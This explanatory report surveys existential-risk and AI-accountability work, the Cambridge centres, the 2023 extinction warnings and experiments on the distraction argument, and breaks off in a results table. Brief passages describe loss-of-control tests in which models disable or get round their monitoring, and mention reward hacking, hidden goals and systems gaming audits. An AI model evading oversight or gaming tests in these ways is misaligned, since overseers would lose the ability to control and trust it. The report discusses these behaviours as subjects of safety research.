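# Combining existential-risk work with accountability for present-day AI

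## The two kinds of work and what combining them means

People try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does in two broad ways. Existential-risk work is research, advocacy or regulation meant to lower the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accountability work is research, advocacy, litigation or regulation that makes those who build or use AI systems explain, answer for and repair the harm the systems do. Such harm includes discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products. The research community behind existential-risk work is usually called AI safety, and the community behind accountability work is usually called AI ethics, though each studies some of the other's problems.

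The two communities often get on badly. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing until he joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this joke is exaggerated, but less than he would like.

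### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later, partly to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and severity (from barely noticeable to crushing). An existential risk is one that would crush almost all future generations. Besides going extinct, humanity could stall permanently far below what it might have achieved, develop fully but in an irreparably bad form, or do well and then ruin its prospects. Permanent loss of control to AI is also an existential risk, even if everyone survives.

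Few people in the AI debate keep to this definition. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that both those who warn of the danger and those who dismiss it use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. That would leave out a world in which people survive but live under machines they cannot correct, an outcome that much existential-risk work aims to prevent.

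Testing a model for loss-of-control behaviour is typical of such work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require three things: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives the opportunity. To measure capability, a tester might order a model to disable the software that monitors it and see whether it can. To measure propensity, the tester gives the model an ordinary task in a simulated workplace where the monitoring gets in the way, without telling it to disable the monitoring. The tester counts how often the model gets round the monitoring over many runs, then changes the details to find out why. Opportunity depends mostly on the customer, who decides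 what accounts and permissions the model receives.

Tests of a single model's behavior provide evidence about components of loss-of-control risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and distinguishes this from evidence that any of them could cause a full loss of control. Experts disagree widely on how likely that outcome is. People could also hand over control gradually or deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and these tests would not detect either.

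### Algorithmic accountability

Accountability is a relation in which an actor owes a forum an explanation of its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a newspaper or an advocacy group that speaks for the people harmed. Anyone setting up such a relation has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) likewise requires both an answer from the actor and possible consequences. A company that publishes a frank account of its software's failings but risks nothing by it is therefore transparent but not accountable.

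The standard example of accountability work is an audit of a hiring system for discrimination. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took about 6,000 entry-level job advertisements from American firms and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

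The measure is the percentage of White-named applicants who got a yes minus the percentage of Black-named applicants who did, so only pairs with a split decision affect it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, found a gap of 1.6 points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. The reversal is striking, but the comparison includes only one model from before 2024, and a bare yes-or-no prompt differs considerably from the products that employers buy.

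The audit alone holds nobody to account because it has no forum, but a lawsuit can provide one. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells recruitment software, must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In this case, Workday is accountable to applicants in court for discrimination, under statutes much older than its software. Such cases are hard to bring partly because the employer, vendor and model developer can each blame another, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in 1996.

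The loss-of-control test and the hiring audit both put a model into an invented situation, change one feature and count how the model responds. The hiring auditor has a human baseline for comparison, a law that forbids discriminatory results and living people who can sue over them, while the loss-of-control tester is gathering early evidence about an event that has never happened.

### Where the two communities came from

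Both fields began to take their present form in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI safety grew out of arguments by Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human goals. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into five engineering problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). These include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers never wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources one has, shaped AI safety's priorities.

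AI ethics has older roots in applied ethics, critical theory and the sociology of technology, and it gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible, documented harm. When a model behaves badly, an AI safety researcher will often suspect a badly specified objective, while an AI ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose objective it was and which long-standing inequalities the training data reflects.

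*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics to two separate disagreements. The first is a factual one about how likely it is that AI will be built that nobody can control. The second is about values. AI safety leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics leans towards protecting those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A person can agree with AI safety on the facts and with AI ethics on what matters most, and such people are obvious candidates for doing both kinds of work.

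The communities also publish in different places. AI ethics has had two conferences of its own since 2018, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its newest research comes out as preprints and blog posts, and the rest goes to the large machine-learning conferences. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is newer and tries to draw both communities. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey's participants through it because it attracts technical safety researchers, which FAccT and AIES mostly do not.

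### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Many writers call accountability work "near-term" and existential-risk work "long-term", labels that no longer fit the expected timing of the harms. Häggström notes that as late as 2021, estimates of when AI might rival humanity for control usually ran to decades, but by 2024 many ran to single-digit years. He proposes dropping the terms, since "long-term" is an odd word for something that leading experts think could happen this decade. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination, the supposedly near-term problems, will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and "long-term" suggests foresight.

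Dates are only part of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the pair of labels runs together four distinctions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects now or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it take in harm at every scale or only the very largest?

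All four are matters of degree, and authors switch between them without noticing. For instance, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already dealing with, but defined long-term issues by how advanced the machines would be.

This confusion leads people to overlook the lasting effects of present systems, which fit neither label. Unjust automated decisions, for example, might entrench an inequality that nobody can later undo. It also leads people to argue about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

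Still, the labels caught on because very extreme harms tend to be speculative. A researcher who wants to work on the worst outcomes must usually accept more guesswork, and one who wants firm evidence usually ends up studying present harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the divide. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he didn't see how anyone could work on it productively yet. His objection was fair then, but it is weaker now that testers can watch actual models evade oversight in simulations.

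### Three ways to combine them

Combining the two could mean that one person or organisation does both. A university centre might study biased welfare software and loss of control under the same director, and Bristow and colleagues suggest that a government could give each concern its own department. But putting both kinds of work in one organisation doesn't guarantee that they inform each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalised coexistence" for arrangements in which one group handles fairness, another handles alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend), and nobody asks how the two interact.

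Separate organisations can instead form a coalition around a demand. They need to agree only on what to do, not on why, which is known as an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, one open letter called for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, and another asked for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. Each member keeps its own staff and donors and can leave the coalition.

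The third possibility is that a single method or law serves both aims, whoever is behind it. Roytburg and Miller give the example of research into why a model produced a given output. AI ethics researchers call this transparency and want it so that an applicant can contest a rejection, while AI safety researchers call it interpretability and want it so that an overseer can catch a hidden goal. A statute with one chapter on hiring software and another on the most capable models may in effect be two separate laws, so the stricter test is whether the same clause serves both aims.

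Writers often call all of this "bridging". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and research problems, and argue only for bridging research problems. They leave open whether the communities or their values could or should be joined. A coalition can therefore succeed without a shared philosophy, and work on a shared research problem may not lead to a coalition.

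### What the two can compete for

The two kinds of work compete most obviously for money, since nobody can spend a grant twice. But a donor who funds existential-risk work might otherwise have given to malaria nets, in which case accountability work has lost no funding.

Public attention is less strictly limited. A front page has only so much room, but a reader alarmed by one story about AI may well read the next. Häggström describes two possibilities. If the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, any attention one side gains is taken from the other. If alarm about one danger increases the total, the other side gains too, provided the total grows by more than the first side's gain. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and researchers began to study it after the extinction warnings of 2023.

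Places on a political agenda are probably the scarcest of the four. A legislature passes few AI laws in a session, a minister has time for a few meetings, and a summit has one programme. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers complain that the existential-risk community has been better organised at getting sympathetic people into influential positions.

Legitimacy means being seen as an expert others should listen to. The two sides can share it without using it up, but either can damage the other's. Critics of existential-risk work call it science fiction or a rich man's worry. Critics of accountability work make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build anything from. A funder or official who accepts either criticism has a reason to stop listening to the side it targets, and may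 then stop funding or meeting with that side.

The best-known complaint about talk of existential risk is the distraction argument. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that such talk draws attention, money and political will away from the harm AI systems are doing now. Many who make this argument add that AI companies benefit, because warnings about a future catastrophe make their products look powerful and weaken the pressure to regulate what they already sell.

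How much the two kinds of work interfere with each other probably depends on the arrangement between them. Arrangements can differ in four ways. The first is who sets the scope, and so decides whether a harm counts as part of the job. The second is who funds the work, and whether they would keep funding it if the other aim took up half the work. The third is whether the two aims share a target, such as the same company or model, or only a method, as the hiring audit and the loss-of-control test do. The fourth is what each side does when a legislator, funder or company offers it what it wants on condition that the other gets nothing.

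## Cambridge's research centres and the case for connecting the two agendas

The University of Cambridge does both kinds of work. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats to human survival, and its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies how AI affects society, including through discrimination. The centres shared some early leaders and have belonged to the same institute since 2023. Researchers at or close to them wrote several of the main arguments for connecting existential-risk work with accountability work.

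### From one centre to two

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a chance meeting between Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written about catastrophic risk. In 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a centre for "extinction-level" risks from technology, including AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Price admitted that some of this sounded like science fiction, but he thought that was a reason to bring it to Cambridge, since any real risk becomes more dangerous if serious researchers avoid it.

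CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. That December its executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, announced a second centre, CFI, in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had granted £10 million over ten years. CSER had developed the proposal, but CFI would stand alone, with branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and at Imperial College London. Its core would be the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI", though its remit would be broader than CSER's. His example of a near-term topic was lethal autonomous weapons, and he did not mention discrimination or privacy.

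The range of research widened when CFI opened in October 2016. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* described ten projects, including work on aligning AI with human values, making machine-learning systems fair and their decisions understandable, democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. By 2026 the balance had shifted further away from existential risk. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists algorithmic transparency, "AI-amplified discrimination and injustice", automated warfare, consciousness and democracy among other CFI topics, but not loss of control. CFI, which existential-risk researchers designed, has thus become the main centre for accountability research at Cambridge.

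The source of the money probably made this easier. Leverhulme had invited proposals for "bold, disruptive thinking" on any subject, and CFI was one of four winners, according to Trinity College, Cambridge. The trust had no stake in either side of the AI debate. If CFI had lost, the £10 million would presumably have gone to an unrelated field, so neither kind of AI work was funded at the other's expense. CSER, by contrast, has taken money from funders concerned with extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants to reduce such risks, gave it $1 million, which paid for a five-year director's post, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

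### What each side could gain from the other

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide between the two camps a mistake. Cave is CFI's academic director and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to found it, so they were also defending the kind of institution they ran. They argued that people who worry about superhuman AI should follow today's disputes, because the resulting policies, research directions and collaborations could still shape events when far more capable systems arrive. They also argued that people who worry about privacy or biased algorithms could use the forecasting and contingency planning that existential-risk researchers do.

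The University of Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* argues that work on present harms tends to arrive late, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions today. Algorithmic bias, for instance, became widely recognised as a problem only after well-publicised failures such as racial bias in software that rated people for parole. The essay recommends studying effects 5 to 15 years away, which researchers can foresee while there is still time to change them. But many forecasts now put AI that rivals humans within that window, so looking 5 to 15 years ahead no longer avoids speculation about it.

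Lessons from present systems may carry over to more powerful ones, but this has to be shown separately for each technique. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) accept that a solution to a safety problem in self-driving cars could help with more capable systems, and that questions of fairness and accountability could become questions of survival once AI has enough influence over the world. But a technique that works now and fails later could do harm by giving people false confidence. A hiring audit of the kind Gao and colleagues ran, for example, assumes that a model treats invented applicants as it would treat real ones. That assumption is reasonable for a simple CV screener but not for a system that can recognise a test and has some reason to pass it.

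*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) focuses more on alliances than on techniques. Seth Baum, who runs an institute on catastrophic risk and has sat on CSER's advisory board, attributes the disagreement to different starting points. "Futurists" start with a concern for all future generations and come to AI because it might affect them, while "presentists" start with existing AI and ask what it does to people. Both care about AI's effects on society, so Baum would redraw the dispute as one between these "societalists" and "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest.

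Baum proposes that societalists work together on professional norms, on technical research that makes any AI system safer, and on policy. In his most developed argument, about norms, he says researchers are easier to recruit to a concern about discrimination or unsafe medical software than to one about superintelligence. If caring about social effects becomes normal in the profession, the norm may last until superintelligence is itself a near-term problem, and some of the recruits may start to think about future generations sooner. Baum cites norms against slavery and racism, and academia's gradual acceptance of interdisciplinary research, as evidence that such norms can last. The academic example is closer to the case of AI researchers, but neither example shows that a concern about today's systems would carry over to superintelligence. Baum's two factions also leave out people who build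 AI to make money, who are neither pursuing knowledge for its own sake nor necessarily trying to benefit society. Their firms now build the most capable systems.

### When small harms add up

In these arguments, present harms are mainly a source of lessons, recruits and precedents. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a closer link, in which present harms help to cause the catastrophe. Most writing on the subject has assumed what she calls the decisive hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe would be abrupt and large-scale. The usual example is a superintelligent system that wipes out humanity while pursuing its own goal. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

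Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of something like a power grid or a financial market affect one another. A small disturbance spreads from one part to others and grows as each failure overloads the next part, until the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. Surveillance can escalate in this way when a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, the government responds with still more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

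She then imagines the year 2040, after several such processes have unfolded at the same time. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these, but each makes the others harder to handle.

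If Kasirzadeh is right, a lawsuit against unlawful surveillance is existential-risk work, even if the lawyers don't see it that way. The hardest part of her hypothesis to establish is that society could not recover. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, so she has to explain why they would fail to this time. She argues that failures in closely connected systems reinforce one another. That is plausible, but a scenario can show only that such a collapse is conceivable, and she does not say where the thresholds lie.

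The hypothesis also covers only part of accountability work, since Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has existential implications. If screening software wrongly rejects a tenant, she has a good complaint whether or not her rejection makes society more fragile. Someone who valued accountability work only for its effect on fragility would give her case a low priority.

### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

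*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that the two agendas can be connected without a shared theory of risk. Matthijs Maas was then a researcher at CSER, and Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. It suits cases where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon and a practical problem cannot wait. Such agreements helped to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible among countries with very different philosophies.

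Stix and Maas expect the main benefit to be influence over policymakers, who may treat two quarrelling groups as lobbies and discount what both say. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems stuck to shared policy goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers instead feuded publicly in 2003, which Stix and Maas consider a missed opportunity to shape policy. These are a few selected cases, and Stix and Maas present it as an assumption that a united front has more influence.

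They suggest four areas for agreement: norms for research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that monitor people or steer their behaviour. The last includes facial recognition. For example, a law could let police scan crowds only with software that an independent auditor has tested. The auditor would publish how often the software wrongly matches people of each race and sex. The police would have to log every search, and a regulator could order them to stop.

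This law gives accountability campaigners most of what they usually want. If the police stop a man because of a false match, he can obtain the log, cite the published error rates and take the force to court. Someone concerned with existential risk could support the same clauses for other reasons. On Kasirzadeh's account, the clauses might interrupt the cycle of surveillance and resistance. Stix and Maas also worry that people in power could someday use AI to keep their values in force indefinitely, which is much harder when a court or regulator can inspect and stop their tools.

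The two agendas' aims diverge once the software improves. If the vendor eliminates the racial gap in errors and passes the audit, a campaigner who objected only to unequal treatment has what they wanted. But for someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule, the police now have a more effective tool and a certificate that makes it easier to buy. Many accountability campaigners would be unhappy too, because they count surveillance itself as a harm, so the disagreement would be partly among the campaigners themselves.

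The two sides would also disagree about whom the law should cover. An accountability campaigner would want it to cover shops, because a shop whose camera mistakes an innocent customer for a known thief has harmed that customer. A single shop's camera hardly matters to someone worried about a permanent police state. The law would also do little about the decisive kind of catastrophe, since a model could escape human control without any police camera being involved. The best argument for the law in that case is Baum's point that near-term policy builds skills and institutions that governments may need later.

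The sharpest conflict would be over how to assign staff. Suppose the auditing body has twenty people and two urgent requests, one to test cameras that police already use and the other to test a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for signs that it evades oversight. Both camps voted for the body, but their agreement doesn't settle which job comes first.

Stix and Maas anticipate this sort of trouble, warning that an incompletely theorised agreement can be brittle because its members do not know which future question will break it. It is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut off a conversation that would have led to a better policy. Their third warning is about vagueness. Everyone can sign a promise of "responsible AI development" and carry on as before, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests commits them to something. Baum cites Moses's proposal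 to word policy generally enough to outlast changes in technology, for example as a rule to choose whichever AI design is "more beneficial to society". Such a rule seems too vague, since the two camps could both endorse it and still disagree about every design.

Baum himself shows how deep the conflict over priorities goes. The belief that all lives count equally leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing software and others to pass over it, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Agreeing on a particular law won't make these people rank their causes alike, and neither will accepting that the long-term risks are serious. AlgorithmWatch, a European accountability group, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes such risks seriously, but it still concentrates on "real, current, and immediate challenges" and objects to the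 outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

### Under one roof

In November 2023, Cambridge brought CSER and CFI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. A third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, develops AI systems. Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that academia can be "riddled with tribalism at times, but we just don't have that". She hoped the institute would model "productive pluralism".

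A launch interview is weak evidence of how colleagues work together, and the formal arrangements are looser than Peters described. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that the centres would "continue work in their respective areas" under its umbrella and collaborate when opportunities arose. In 2026 they still have separate leaders, with Sonja Amadae directing CSER and Cave and Rachel Adams running CFI, according to the institute's *People* page. None of the first fifteen academics listed alphabetically on its *Academic staff* page has a post in more than one centre, though colleagues in different centres can still write papers together.

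A few senior people have worked across the two centres. Price co-founded CSER and then became CFI's academic director. Ó hÉigeartaigh went from running CSER to directing AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme the two centres share. The programme is their clearest joint venture, and its stated aim is to shape "the long-term impacts of AI". It studies how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects and which policies might improve them. It therefore brings staff from both centres together mostly on the long-term agenda, while research on discrimination remains with CFI. This arrangement looks closer to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence than to integrating the two agendas.

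The coexistence of the two agendas has had advantages. Existential-risk researchers used their standing at a famous university to win a large grant, broad enough to fund work on both fairness and alignment in one centre, CFI, for a decade. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with bringing AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. A senior civil servant confirms that Cave "heavily shaped" the body's early programme.

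However, she credits his grasp of the ethical problems, and nothing in her account depends on CFI's ties to existential-risk research. A separate ethics centre with the same money and staff might have done just as well. To show that the connection helped, someone would have to compare Cambridge with similar centres that work separately, or point to findings that neither centre could have reached alone. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right that the problems are linked, but sharing an institute could still add little.

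The funding that let CFI work on such a wide range of topics is also changing. The ten-year grant would have run out in October 2026 if counted from the centre's opening. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now invites donations from philanthropists and companies that share the centre's mission. CSER has a separate appeal, so a donor who cares about only one of the two agendas can fund that one alone.

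## The 2023 warnings of extinction and whether they drew attention from present harms

The two agendas have coexisted at Cambridge without much friction, but their supporters clashed publicly in 2023. A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, hundreds of scientists and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from people AI systems were already harming. Their objection is partly factual, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

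### Two warnings and the replies

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take all the jobs, and whether they should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. They wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. Accountability campaigners wanted much of this too. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and, from Cambridge, Price, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

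The institute cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". The paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is about the harm that ever larger language models do, from bias to energy use. Leach (2026) recounts in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Google ousted Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after she helped write the paper.

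The four objected within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as the watermarks, and had made some of them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Axbom (2023) quotes them calling the institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the far future, here one with space colonies and trillions of digital people. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they attribute the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited supporters of the institute that published it. The Musk Foundation was one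 of that institute's major donors.

The two sides shared some demands and disagreed mainly about whom to blame. People who fear "powerful digital minds" tend to ask whether anyone can control them, while Gebru and her co-authors asked which company had deployed a system and who bore the harm.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a second warning, only one sentence long. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risk of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The sentence makes no policy demand and does not mention present harms. The center added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*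 (2023) that it was "crucial" to address the harm people already felt, but the signatories had signed only the sentence.

Critics found this warning worse than the letter. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website of the research group fast.ai, argued that the executives who had signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they didn't believe this, it said, extinction was hardly as urgent as a pandemic. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed what they considered the real threat, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages.

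In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* sided with the critics. It argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that this picture also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

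Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses *Nature*'s editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He takes commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Anyone who dismisses the danger must be confident that the risk is below that limit, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise to be. He considers the objection that this logic would let any far-fetched story stop any project if the story were terrible enough, and answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price had signed the pause letter himself, but his point seems right, and the editors did need better grounds for calling the warnings "fearmongering". However, his point does not answer the distraction argument,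 because a risk can deserve serious attention and still receive more than its share.

### The protest over Bletchley Park

The dispute reached governments when Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain also founded a government institute to test AI models around that time. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak in protest. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States among them. They called the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, and said the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they wrote, workers were being fired by algorithm and lenders were profiling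 people by postcode.

The protesters argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they asked for an equal seat at the table. A few critics did get in, including Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute and attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she warned ministers and executives about the growing power of a handful of companies.

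The government said that it did not mean its choice of subject to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, and that existing international processes and national governments could deal with those problems better. Of the summit's four round tables on risk, three covered topics close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda and colleagues reduce the distraction argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. They ask whether each effect meets three conditions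 the argument requires: that it exists, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it takes something away from work on present harms.

Critics have also made claims about the public's worries and about grants, which this version leaves out. With those added, the argument contains five claims, each needing its own kind of evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs.
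2. Stories about extinction push stories about present harms out of the news.
3. Legislators spend time on future AI that they would otherwise spend on present AI.
4. Money goes to AI companies or to existential-risk work instead of accountability work.
5. Companies encourage talk of extinction because it protects them from regulation.

The claim about companies' motives differs somewhat from the other four, since a company could try to distract people and fail. The other four claims depend on something being scarce. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who criticised the extinction statement, argued explicitly that research funding and attention are limited. Swoboda and colleagues raise the possibility, which Häggström also described, that alarm about one danger increases attention to other dangers. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they have a stake in the debate.

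### Public concern

The best test of the claim about public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

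Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

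In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. Because they tested many hypotheses, some effects would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

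| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
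| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
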